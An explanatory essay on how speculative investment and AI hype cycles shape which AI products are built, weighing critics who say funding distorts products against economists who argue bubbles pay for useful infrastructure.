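# AI hype cycles and how speculative investment shapes which AI products get built and released

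## How investor money reaches AI products

AI companies spend large sums years before they can hope to earn them back. A new model requires thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and researchers who are in short supply. Many companies cannot cover these costs from sales, so they rely on investors, who provide money in return for a share of any later profits. Much of this investment is speculative, meaning that investors expect the company to be worth much more in future and its present profits do little to support the price they pay. Investors therefore have some influence over which products companies build, how they describe them and when they release them.

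### Who pays

Venture capital funds buy shares in young private companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion of venture funding in the third quarter, with billions going into a small number of AI deals, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). AI companies now receive almost two thirds of all venture funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

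Large technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google's owner Alphabet pay for AI mostly with profits from older businesses like advertising, software and cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). Most of the money goes to capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and their chips. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion in such spending on AI in 2026. The same companies also invest in start-ups. Huxiu's *资本即产能* ("Capital is production capacity", 2026), a Chinese review of American venture capital, attributes 87.9% of the value of US AI venture deals to corporate investors. That share probably counts the full value of any deal that a corporation joined. The article's numbers also need some caution because it understates one famous 2026 share sale almost ninefold.

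Banks and bond buyers lend money, so they get back only the loan plus interest, however well the product sells. They therefore look for borrowers who can pay every year and have little interest in a company that might one day be worth a hundred times as much. Wang and Chen think borrowing is worth watching. In older theories of financial crisis, credit plays a central part in turning excitement about a new technology into a crash, and those theories would fit AI better if debt paid for more of the data centres.

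Stock market investors could already buy shares in Microsoft or Alphabet, but until 2026 they could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable models). Anthropic held its IPO, its first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026), passing the $75 billion that the rocket and AI company SpaceX had raised in June. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, meaning individuals who invest their own savings. *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (Scripps News, 2026) mentions investors' fears of an AI bubble alongside the record.

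### What a bubble is

The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth today, counting only the cash that its owner can expect it to pay. Later cash counts for less: an investor who requires 8% a year will give up $100 today only for $108 or more next year. A bubble is a period in which prices stand well above fundamental value because buyers expect to resell at higher prices. Wang and Chen use the standard equation:

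price = fundamental part + bubble part

In a simple example, a share trades at 100, of which 60 is fundamental value and 40 is bubble. Investors require a return of 8% a year. Each year there is a 20% chance that the bubble bursts, which would wipe out the bubble part and leave the fundamental part unchanged. For the bubble part to be worth 40 now, its average value a year from now must be 40 × 1.08 = 43.20. Since there is a 20% chance it will be worth nothing, it must be worth 43.20 / 0.8 = 54 if the bubble survives. The bubble part must therefore grow by 35% a year for as long as the bubble lasts (1.08 / 0.8 = 1.35).

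An investor who knows all this may still hold the share. The fundamental part, including any cash the company pays out, grows by 8% to 64.80. The owner has 118.80 if the bubble survives the year and 64.80 if it bursts. The average, weighted by the odds, is 108, which gives the owner the required 8% return. The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation* describes the general conclusion of the economists Blanchard and Watson that a bubble can persist even when rational investors are certain it will collapse, because they do not know when.

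While the bubble lasts, it makes up a growing share of the price. It has about a one in three chance of lasting five years. If it does, and the company pays out nothing in the meantime, the bubble part of the price would be 179 and the fundamental part 88. Blanchard and Watson also suggested that the chance of survival might depend on the bubble's age or on how far the price had moved from fundamental value. If the yearly chance of bursting rose from 20% to 30%, the bubble would have to grow by 54% a year while it survived. These figures assume that investors care only about average returns, and investors who dislike risk would want even faster growth.

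Sceptics could push the price down by short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. But a short seller of the share above loses 18.80 in the first year four times out of five, and may run out of money before being proved right. Wang and Chen list several reasons why bubbles last: betting against them is risky, many pessimists have no means of doing so, and some sophisticated traders prefer to buy into the bubble. If pessimists cannot act on their views, optimists set the price. This particularly affects private start-ups, because sceptics can hardly ever borrow their shares.

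Nobody can observe the fundamental part of a share's price, so analysts have to estimate it, and small changes in their assumptions change the estimate a lot. Suppose the share will pay 2.40 in cash next year, and that this payment will then grow forever at a steady rate that no one can know today. The usual formula divides next year's cash by the required return minus the growth rate. If the required return is 8% and growth is 4%, the fundamental value is 2.40 / (0.08 − 0.04) = 60, so 40 of the price of 100 is bubble. If growth is 5.6%, the fundamental value is 2.40 / 0.024 = 100, and there is no bubble.

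Economists call this the joint-test problem, an idea Wang and Chen take from the economist Eugene Fama. Any test of whether a price is too high also tests the assumption about what the asset is worth, so a failed test may mean that either the price or the assumption is wrong. Statistical tests that use only price movements avoid estimating value and can detect explosive growth, but they cannot show that the growth was unreasonable. Wang and Chen therefore combine several kinds of evidence and judge each part of the industry separately. As of May 2026, they saw bubble-like pricing in private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects, but much firmer support for the prices of the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure.

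### The hype cycle

Business people tend to describe AI enthusiasm with a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology consultancy Gartner, drew in 1995. It plots expectations over time, with named stages. A breakthrough or product launch gets people talking (the "innovation trigger"). Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", where there is more excitement than proof. Early users report poor performance and low returns, and interest sinks into a "trough of disillusionment". Interest then climbs more slowly along the "slope of enlightenment" as companies learn what the technology is good for, and finally reaches a "plateau of productivity" with mainstream use. Gartner updates its charts every year and marks each technology as a dot on the curve.

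Gartner's analysts place technologies on the chart by judgement, after much argument, though Gartner calls it an "objective map". The evidence that technologies follow the curve is weak. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for the pattern and found inconsistencies. In the same year, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which appeared in Machine Learning Times. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "Not that well." Of the technologies on the first chart, object-oriented programming had become commonplace, emergent computing had disappeared, and speech recognition had taken decades longer than the chart implied.

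In August 2024, The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into despondency never recover. Many others spread without going through this cycle. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation study, describes a plausible mechanism for the cycle, in which feedback between media attention, expectations and technical progress is enough to make expectations overshoot. The simulations show that the pattern can arise, but not that it usually does.

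In August 2024 Gartner (2024) placed generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, past the peak of its hype cycle, but in October 2026 Gartner (2026) still described AI investment as strong, though with uneven results for the companies buying it. Only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner expected companies to cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Investment in a technology can evidently keep rising while customers grow disappointed with one use of it.

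The phrase "hype cycle" is still useful in a looser sense, for a rise in expectations and funding followed by disappointment and sometimes recovery. Railway shares in the 1840s and internet shares around 2000 both fit this pattern.

### Four routes from money to product

Investors' enthusiasm affects a product only by changing what its makers do. It can do this in four main ways. All four can occur without a bubble, because a company would face the same pressures even if its investors had judged its prospects perfectly. A bubble makes the pressures stronger and pushes companies to build for customers who may never turn up.

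A start-up raising venture capital has to show investors that it could become enormous, because a fund's few big successes must make up for its many failures. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups and wants to triple its money. If seven fail and two only return the original investment, the tenth has to return $280 million. Such a fund will therefore prefer a start-up with heavy losses, fast-growing use and a story about a vast market to one with steady customers and a modest profit. Start-ups usually have a year or two before their cash runs out, so they also have an incentive to build whatever will impress investors by the next funding round.

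A venture fund profits by selling its shares at a higher price, and until it sells, a new round at a higher valuation is the main sign that it will be able to. Wang and Chen note that the theory of bubbles sustained by resale is useful for companies whose valuations depend on future access to capital rather than on current profits. Huxiu mentions an AI chip company whose valuation doubled within 26 days in the third quarter of 2026. Hardly any chip changes much in 26 days, so the increase probably came from a change in investors' expectations. Big rounds also change the standard for everybody else. International Business Times observes that other founders are compared with the pace set by the best-funded group. A founder whose product has no AI in it is competing for the remaining third of the money, and so has an obvious reason to add AI.

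Managers of a listed company care about its share price because they often receive part of their pay in shares, and because the company can use shares to hire people and buy other firms. The price depends on cash expected over many years, so news about the distant future can move it today. In the earlier example, with 2.40 of cash next year and growth of 4%, the share was worth 60. If investors come to expect growth of 4.5%, it is worth about 68.60, a gain of 14%, even though this year's business is unchanged. The gain in the company's share value can therefore exceed the cost of an AI product before the product has any customers, provided that investors believe in it. Investors may also lower their estimate of a company's growth if it stays quiet about AI while its competitors make announcements every month, even if its existing products sell as well as ever.

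A **compute commitment** is a contract to pay for computing capacity over future years, and the buyer often cannot cancel it. Labs sign these contracts because data centres take years to build, and a lab without chips has nothing to sell when demand arrives. Suppose a lab commits to paying $10 billion a year for five years and has another $4 billion a year in other expenses. It needs $14 billion a year. If customers pay it $8 billion a year, it has to raise the other $6 billion from investors each year, so it has to keep both investors and customers enthusiastic.

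The $10 billion is due whether or not the chips are used. Once the contract is signed, almost any product that uses spare capacity and earns more than the small extra cost of running it will improve the accounts. This favours products that sell quickly and in volume. It also weakens the case for delaying a finished model's release for further work, because the chips reserved for its customers cost money in the meantime.

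Sometimes the company that sells computing capacity to an AI lab also invests in it. According to Huxiu, cloud companies tie their investments to long cloud contracts, and the chip maker Nvidia put more than $40 billion into shares of AI companies in the first four months of 2026. In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier can report the spending as sales, although part of the money was originally its own. Taking such money probably settles some product questions early for the lab, such as whose chips its models run on and whose cloud service it sells them through.

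A company that has raised a lot of money can sell below cost for a long time. Suppose a lab spends $10 a month to serve each chatbot user and charges $5. With 50 million users, it loses $3 billion a year. According to Huxiu, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round that closed at the end of March 2026, enough to cover a loss of that size for about forty years. A competitor with $3 billion could match the price for one year.

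The competitor might also raise more money, and would then have to promise investors growth on a similar scale. It might release its next model early, hoping to win users before its cash runs out. Or it might give up on the general public and build for buyers whose needs a cheap chatbot can't meet, such as hospitals or law firms that need software fitted to their own records. In that last case, investors have changed what a company makes without having invested in it.

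## The view that speculation distorts AI products

Critics of the AI boom argue that the way companies raise money makes their products worse. Companies attract investors by promising things that no existing product can do. To keep these promises believable, they relabel old products, release unfinished ones or build things mainly to impress. Some of the harm falls on the public, even if the boom never ends in a crash.

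### From promise to product

In his lecture *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (Pluralistic, 2025), the writer Cory Doctorow explained why even rich companies need such promises. Investors pay more for companies they expect to grow. By Doctorow's figures, they value each dollar of Amazon's profit at $36 and each dollar of the retailer Target's at $10. Amazon can therefore usually outbid Target for staff and acquisitions by paying in shares. But a company that already has 90% of its market, as Google does in search, cannot grow much more there, and its share price may collapse once investors notice. In early 2022 Facebook told investors that its American growth had been slightly slower than expected, and its shares lost $240 billion of value in a day.

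Doctorow concludes that executives always need another growth story. Before AI, they had online video, cryptocurrency and the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds. He accepts that they would like each bet to succeed, but he thinks their main aim is to keep investors convinced until the next one comes along.

Most start-ups have no profit, so investors have little to judge them by except their promises. In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience that the company had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might. He had given investors a "soft promise" that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, found that OpenAI tended to use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) when it was raising money or facing bad publicity.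 OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company published the charter less than a year before it changed its structure to admit more investors, and it put AGI in the headline of its announcement when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The pattern is loose, though, as OpenAI's January 2023 announcement of a further $10 billion from Microsoft left AGI out.

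A merely helpful product cannot fulfil promises on this scale. Doctorow gives the example of a hospital that uses AI for a second opinion on every scan. Its radiologists might then read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100 and miss fewer tumours. Patients would gain, but nobody is investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make radiology more expensive. The pitch that justifies the investment is that the hospital can dismiss nine in ten radiologists, save $20 million a year and give half of it to the AI company. The remaining radiologists would have to check the AI's work too fast to be careful, and would take the blame for its mistakes.

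Critics say companies offer things that resemble the promised product until someone can build it. At the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2026, LG showed a home robot that folded laundry very slowly and sometimes failed. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron, who attended, says LG had no intention of releasing it (*This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble*, 2026). Doctorow thinks image generators are also a kind of advertisement. He argues that their purpose must be to amaze the public, because the combined wages of all commercial illustrators would not repay the cost of the technology. That does not quite follow, since a company may also offer image generators because its subscribers like them.

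Companies can also attract investors by exaggerating their use of AI, a practice called AI washing. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review of Doctorow's later book, repeats his example of General Motors' Cruise cars. GM presented the cars as self-driving, but Doctorow says remote engineers had to steer them. He thinks GM hoped investors would mistake an old carmaker for a technology company.

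The same pressure may lead companies to rush releases. Google had held back its own chatbot, partly for fear of bad press. According to Merchant, after ChatGPT became a hit in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" and raced to release a rival. But it might have hurried just as much to keep its users, regardless of its share price.

In *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), the journalist Jeremy Hsu describes how the AI boom harms the public even without a crash. American utilities plan to invest about $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030 as data centres multiply, and they recover the money from all their customers. They won approval for about $29 billion in rate increases in the first half of 2025, up from $12 billion a year earlier. The labour economist Ron Hetrick told Hsu that many other industries had gone without development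 for three years. A crash would bring losses for the 62% of Americans who own shares, leave behind unneeded power lines, and perhaps lead to another government rescue of the financial system. Regulators can limit the cost to households by setting separate electricity rates for very large users, which nearly 30 states have proposed or approved.

### Four kinds of speculation

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines how a promise can attract money for years before anyone fulfils it. Ordinary hype fades when a particular product disappoints. "Deep hype", the paper's term for promises to transform civilisation at no fixed date, can survive many disappointing products because hardly anyone can check such promises in the present. The paper's main example is AGI, where venture capital keeps the hype going by speculating in four ways.

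Venture capitalists speculate imaginatively when they invest based on how they picture a future economy. Altman has written that the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically because of AGI. Investors who act on this prediction have to imagine which companies would profit, with no past example to guide them.

Investors speculate when they fund companies that have no profit in sight, hoping for enormous growth. In April 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $300 billion. At the time, it was the largest sum a private technology start-up had ever raised in one round.

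Investors speculate on technology when they bet on something that nobody has built. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a March 2025 newspaper report that the start-up Safe Superintelligence was already worth $30 billion. Its founder had left OpenAI only the year before, and superintelligence did not yet exist.

Investors speculate on ethical grounds when they back projects promoted as protecting humanity's future, which makes a risky investment look like a duty. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that AI could prevent many deaths, and that allowing those deaths by slowing its development would be "a form of murder".

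Speculative investment weakens the link between a product's current success and its funding. Merchant mentions an OpenAI representative who defended the video generator Sora as an important step towards AGI, arguing that a system has to know how people think to make good videos of them. A product defended this way can lose money for years without being considered a failure.

Companies can also choose how to define AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that it would mean a system that could earn at least $100 billion in profit, which is very different from the definition in OpenAI's charter. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived. He was answering an interviewer who had defined it as AI that could build a company worth $1 billion.

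Belsunces Gonçalves sometimes treats the feasibility of AGI as disputed and sometimes calls AGI "not technically feasible". The evidence is a reading of statements by industry leaders, which shows that they made very large promises but cannot show that the promises are false.

Some promises come with dates, and writers have checked them. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted superhuman AI for every digital task by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that Musk had just pushed back the date. Musk seems atypical, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI researchers and forecasters with excellent records had all expected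 too little. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally happened within six to 18. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts any claim about AI's abilities as hype if it lacks support from evidence or rigorous theory, so a claim can be hype by this definition and still come true.

### Claims about finance and claims about products

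Much of the critics' evidence is about finance, and a company with shaky finances can still make a good product. Hsu writes that by June 2025 the largest technology companies were spending 60% of their operating cash flow on items such as data centres and chips, and had begun to borrow in ways that can hide risk. Meta, for example, raised $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its own balance sheet.

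Hsu cites MIT researchers who found that 95% of companies got no return from their trials of generative AI. That figure dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The trials may also have failed for reasons other than weak models. According to a passage quoted in Zitron's newsletter (*How to Argue With an AI Booster*), the researchers blamed tools that did not adapt, lacked context or could not remember earlier work. Zitron concludes that the products do not work.

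In *AI Had Better Work Out* (October 2026), Zitron warns that nine companies tied to AI make up 46.5% of the NASDAQ 100, an index of large companies on the American Nasdaq exchange. Shares also make up 37.9% of American household wealth, so a crash would hurt ordinary savers. In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (December 2026), he cites a Federal Reserve count of more than $3 trillion in obligations that do not appear on the largest technology companies' balance sheets. These are leases that have yet to start, contracts the companies must pay whatever happens, and guarantees on other companies' leases. He adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments, for a total of about $4.6 trillion. This probably counts some of the same computers twice, once when a lab promises to pay a cloud company and again when the cloud company promises to pay its landlord. These obligations affect products only indirectly, by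 making the companies more desperate for sales.

Zitron argues in *Software Has Eaten The Media* that investors reward growth whether or not the product is good. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), he complains that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon made their software more and more convoluted, then added an AI tool that made it worse. His evidence is mostly his own experience, such as a spell-checker that underlines a mistake without offering a correction.

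The programmer Dan Luu, who used to work at Google, has a different explanation for why Google's advertisements confuse people who are searching, which is one of Zitron's complaints. In 2013 a Google engineer told Luu that every small change that made advertisements look more like search results earned the company more money, so the changes would continue. If that is right, Google spoiled the product for ordinary profit, and speculation played no part. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu also doubts that companies add AI out of desperation. In 2024 Zitron called Meta a dying company and said that technology firms would force AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. But in the first half of 2026, revenue grew by 30% at Meta, 23% at Google's parent company and 18% at Microsoft. Doctorow's version fits these figures better because it requires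 only that executives fear a slowdown, but that also makes it harder to test.

### Weak technology or badly directed technology

Critics disagree about how good the technology is. Marcus and Zitron think it is weak. Marcus stresses that AI models still make things up and cannot match the best human writers. Zitron grants that language models can speed up small tasks but finds them too unreliable for important work and far too expensive. If they are right, companies distort their products to hide that the technology cannot do the job.

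This view has done badly as a forecast. In January 2026 Zitron said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". He had also expected the bubble to burst by the middle of 2026 and thought that Cursor, an AI coding tool, could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) records that it sold for $60 billion. The buyer may have been speculating too, so the price proves little about the product, but Todd's evidence of rapid progress is harder to dismiss. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, Heer (2026) wishes that journalists would turn to more careful critics, since financial experts have raised plenty of sober concerns about the spending.

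Doctorow thinks that AI can be useful but that investors' money steers it toward the wrong uses. He calls a person whom a machine assists a "centaur", and a person who serves a machine a "reverse centaur". An experienced programmer who decides when to use AI is a centaur. An Amazon driver who loses points when cameras detect singing or looking the wrong way is a reverse centaur. Many AI tools could assist people, Doctorow argues, but companies fund them to replace well-paid workers and leave the rest supervising machines. In a 2026 interview with *Jacobin*, *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, he dismissed worrying about whether AI can do your job as unproductive, because he cares more about whom the machine serves.

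He does not quite keep to this himself, because he insists in the lecture that AI can't do your job, and his radiology example depends on that claim. If a machine read scans as well as the radiologists it replaced, patients would get an equally good service for less money, and the radiologists would bear the harm. As AI improves, critics who argue this way will have to rely more on who gains and who loses, and less on shoddy products.

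The disagreement matters for predicting what happens if investment runs out. Weak products should disappear once investors stop paying for them, but strong products that serve employers at their workers' expense would survive, and better models would increase the harm.

### What would count against the view

A crash would show that investors had paid too much, but not that the products were bad. As Wang and Chen put it, "a technology can succeed while many assets disappoint". Nor would steady share prices refute the critics, who expect the public to pay either way. Several other observations would weaken their case:

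- Companies with little speculative money make much the same products, at the same speed, as companies with a lot of it. China might offer a comparison. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society told Hsu that its policy centres on using AI in factories, logistics and public services.
- Share prices and funding rise when AI products work or earn money, but not when a company merely mentions AI.
- Customers keep using AI features when these are optional and they have to pay the full cost. Zitron has guessed that language models would be about a $30 billion-a-year industry without what he calls "insane financialization", according to Heer. Much larger sales to customers who are not themselves spending investors' money would prove him wrong.
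- Companies test new models for as long after a big funding round as they did before it.
- Tools that assist workers attract money as easily as tools that replace them.
- Data-centre owners pay for the power lines and plants that they need, including those left over if they close early.

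## The view that bubbles pay for useful technology

People who defend bubbles agree with critics that a boom pays for many bad products and that many of its investors will lose money. But they argue that careful investors would have turned down the good products too, because nobody can tell in advance which ones they are.

### Why careful investors build too little

An invention usually helps many people who never pay the inventor. Rivals copy it, and customers find uses worth far more than the price. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, argues that innovation is worth several times as much to society as to the innovator, and that investors always underfund it. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will bring its owners $90 million and everyone else $300 million. An investor who considers only the owners' return will refuse to fund it, but a speculator who expects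 to sell the shares for $150 million next year will.

That speculator would have paid just as readily for a project that benefited no one else. The argument therefore holds only if bubbles tend to form around technologies that greatly benefit people other than their investors.

In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*, William Janeway, a longtime venture capitalist, describes economic growth as a process of "trial and error and error and error". Somebody has to build canals, railways or computer networks before anyone knows what they will be good for, and no one can calculate the odds of success. The money therefore has to come from people who do not insist on a calculated return. Governments sometimes provide it, and so did large corporations that had enough spare profit to run research laboratories. Speculators also provide it, since they can make money on the shares even if the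 project fails.

A new technology can take decades to find a good use. *In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals* (Janeway, 2025) gives two examples. Americans began building railways in 1828, but the mail-order pioneer Montgomery Ward opened only in 1872. Engineers first demonstrated a forerunner of the internet in 1972, and Amazon followed in 1994. These examples somewhat overstate the delay, because railways carried passengers and freight long before 1872. But even a much shorter wait would deter an investor who wanted profits within five years.

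Janeway judges a bubble by whether the thing investors are buying could make the economy more productive, and whether they are buying it with their own money or with loans. The American housing boom of the 2000s failed on both counts. Speculators in the internet boom mostly bought shares, so the crash did modest damage. In *Productive Bubbles*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Janeway advises governments to let speculation run its course if it involves little debt, even when the thing being bought looks useless, because suppressing it might leave investors too timid to fund something valuable later.

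### Installation, crash and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez thinks bubbles of this kind recur about every half century, as a normal part of how economies adopt new technology. In *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, Perez (2009) counts five technological revolutions since 1771, each of which goes through much the same stages. The latest began with Intel's microprocessor in 1971.

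First, the old industries run out of new products and customers. Financiers can move their money more easily than factories and their managers can change direction, so they leave the established companies and back new entrepreneurs. This starts the installation period, which lasts two or three decades. Many companies fail, but a few succeed so well that investors look for others like them, and eventually there is more money than good projects.

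By then the engineers know what they can build. The canal builders of the 1790s could promise to connect almost any two rivers and keep the promise. Investors wrongly conclude that profits are certain too, although competition is making them harder to predict. They start buying shares to resell rather than for the dividends. Technology companies rose from 12% of the value of the American stock market in 1997 to 35% at the peak in 2000, while profits outside the financial sector hardly grew.

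In Perez's account, the bubble is useful because it pays for networks that investors seeking steady dividends would decline. A railway or telephone network is of little use until it reaches most places, so its builders need a great deal of money early and cannot repay it for years. Investors who want dividends would not wait that long, but speculators don't have to, because they expect to sell their shares to somebody else within months.

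Then prices crash and investors lose their money, but the network remains, along with a few strong companies and a generation of managers who know how to use the technology. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads through the whole economy and living standards rise more evenly. Perez stresses that a crash alone does not bring this about, because financiers have got used to quick returns and governments have to restrain them before companies can plan for the long term again.

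The present revolution, which began in 1971, has not followed Perez's timetable. She expected a revolution to run its full course in fifty to sixty years, and 55 have now passed. The technology crash of 2000 did not lead to strict regulation of finance, so she treated it and the crash of 2007–08 as two halves of a single turning point. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who met Perez in 2005, has asked her from time to time when the deployment period would begin, and she has kept answering that the necessary financial correction had not yet happened. A theory whose turning point can be postponed like this is hard to test, especially with only five revolutions to study.

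Perez also does not see AI as a revolution of its own. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she compares it to plastics, which transformed many industries in the middle of the age of oil and mass production. On this reading, computing has already had its decades of free experiment and now lacks public policy that makes it more profitable to invest in useful production than to trade shares. Writers who cite Perez to defend today's AI spending often leave this out. In August 2025, she said that every earlier cycle of innovation had its crashes and that today's "is no different" (quoted on her website's *In the press* page).

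### Conviction as a way of coordinating

Perez is mainly concerned with what bubbles build, while Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber's book *Boom* (2024) focuses more on how bubbles get people to act at the same time. They argue that a vivid picture of the future persuades engineers, founders and investors to commit together, so that they run many experiments at once instead of slowly, one after another.

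Shared optimism could help fund projects that depend on one another. Suppose a power company, a data-centre builder and a software firm each have a project that returns three times its cost if the other two go ahead and nothing otherwise. If each firm thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of investing, it puts the chance that both will at 25%. Its own project then has an expected return of only 0.75 times its cost, so all three firms refuse. If shared optimism raises the 50% to 80%, the chance that both will invest becomes 64%, the expected return rises to 1.92 times the cost, and all three go ahead and earn the threefold return.

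The calculation assumes that customers will come once all three firms have built. Enthusiasm can lead the firms to trust one another, but it cannot create a use for what they build, and they can coordinate on a bad idea as easily as on a good one.

The analyst Ben Thompson applied the argument to AI in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, published in November 2025. His favourite product of the internet boom is a feature that Microsoft added to its browser in 1999 while trying to beat Netscape. It let a web page fetch new information without reloading, which eventually let people work in a browser and so weakened Microsoft's hold on office software. His AI examples are two start-ups. Substrate is trying to build a new kind of chip-making machine, and Extropic has announced a chip that works with probabilities. He does not know whether either will succeed, but thinks neither would have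 raised money so easily in calmer times. He contrasts them with virtual reality, where Meta has reported costs of $83.2 billion against revenue of $10.8 billion since late 2020. Thompson wonders whether many competing start-ups would have achieved more with that much money than one company did.

Part of the case depends on how Hobart and Huber define a bubble. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) finds their claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", partly because they redefine the word in ways that support the claim. For example, they count the Apollo space programme as a bubble. No one could buy a share in Apollo and resell it at a higher price, so it may be good evidence for shared conviction, but not for speculative investment.

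### A bubble shape without a bubble

Investors in a boom may not overpay, although all these writers assume they do. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which shares in a new technology soar and then collapse even though every buyer is rational.

The model has a large old economy and a tiny new one that uses the new technology. Nobody knows how much the technology would change productivity if everyone adopted it, and at first a loss is as likely as a gain. Investors watch the new companies' results and revise their estimate. Since the economy cannot switch back, they adopt the technology widely only when the expected gain is large enough, and they require a larger gain if they are still very uncertain.

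Investors in the model always begin with a small-scale trial because trials are free. If trials cost money, investors would start with the most uncertain technologies, other things being equal, because they can drop a failure and keep a success. Preferring long shots can therefore be quite sensible.

The price pattern comes from a change in the kind of risk investors face. An investor with 1% of their savings in railway shares loses little if railways turn out badly. Once farms and factories depend on railways, the same outcome would hurt almost every share at once, so diversifying would not protect investors. They therefore demand a higher return for holding railway shares, which lowers the price.

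The share from the earlier example, worth 60 with 2.40 of cash due next year, can show the effect. If trials go well and investors, who require an 8% return, come to expect growth of 5% instead of 4%, the share rises to 2.40 / 0.03 = 80. If more good news then raises expected growth to 5.5%, but also makes wide adoption so likely that investors require a 10% return, the share falls to 2.40 / 0.045, or about 53.

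Nobody in the model expects the fall. Most new technologies never spread through the whole economy, and their shares never follow this pattern. Historians look back at the share prices of only the few that did spread, so they see what looks like a bubble every time.

Pástor and Veronesi found signs of the change in risk in both the railway and internet booms. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq's typical swings tripled in size, and its tendency to move with the rest of the market doubled. American railway shares fell further than other shares in the years up to 1857, which is about when Pástor and Veronesi think it became clear that railways would spread across the country.

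Pástor and Veronesi's model only partly supports the view that bubbles are useful. It weakens the critics' case, since a collapse in prices would no longer prove that investors had been foolish. But the new companies in the model grow only by reinvesting what they produce, so a high share price brings them no extra money. If Pástor and Veronesi are right, investors may not have been over-enthusiastic at all, in which case over-enthusiasm did not pay for the technology.

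A recent paper also raises doubts about the model, which won a major finance prize in 2025, as Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) reports, just as interest in AI shares made it topical. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) reran the original code. With the model's standard settings, share prices rose and then fell only when the economy had a single fixed date on which to adopt the technology or give it up for good. Near such a date, a little good news can change the outlook from "never" to "now", and risk jumps. When the economy could adopt at any time, risk grew gradually and prices rose throughout. For that version, Pástor and Veronesi had shown a fall in the ratio of share price to the companies' capital, which can fall while prices rise.

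Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the pattern that distinguishes the model, in which share prices fall while expected profits are still rising. They did not find it in the internet crash, when profits fell steeply along with prices. In the AI boom, both have been rising together. The theory is therefore a doubtful guide to AI shares, though those shares may still be risky. Writers on the European Central Bank's blog concluded in August 2026 that research on past technological revolutions pointed to a likely fall in share prices.

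### Who loses and who gains

Even if a bubble leaves society richer, the people who paid for it may not benefit. Morck expects investors who arrive last to earn little. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2013), in *Winners and Losers*, model an economy in which the gains from innovation are spread unevenly and shareholders do not capture all of them. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how businesses that use AI tools could prosper while competition keeps the companies that make them from earning enough to repay their investors.

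Data centres and models cost a great deal to build, but serving one more customer costs little. Competitors will cut prices towards that small extra cost, and Janeway (2025) warns in *Ai, Britain's 1846 Railway Mania and Tulips* that every provider loses money at such prices. Electricity companies had the same problem, which governments solved by granting them regional monopolies and regulating their prices.

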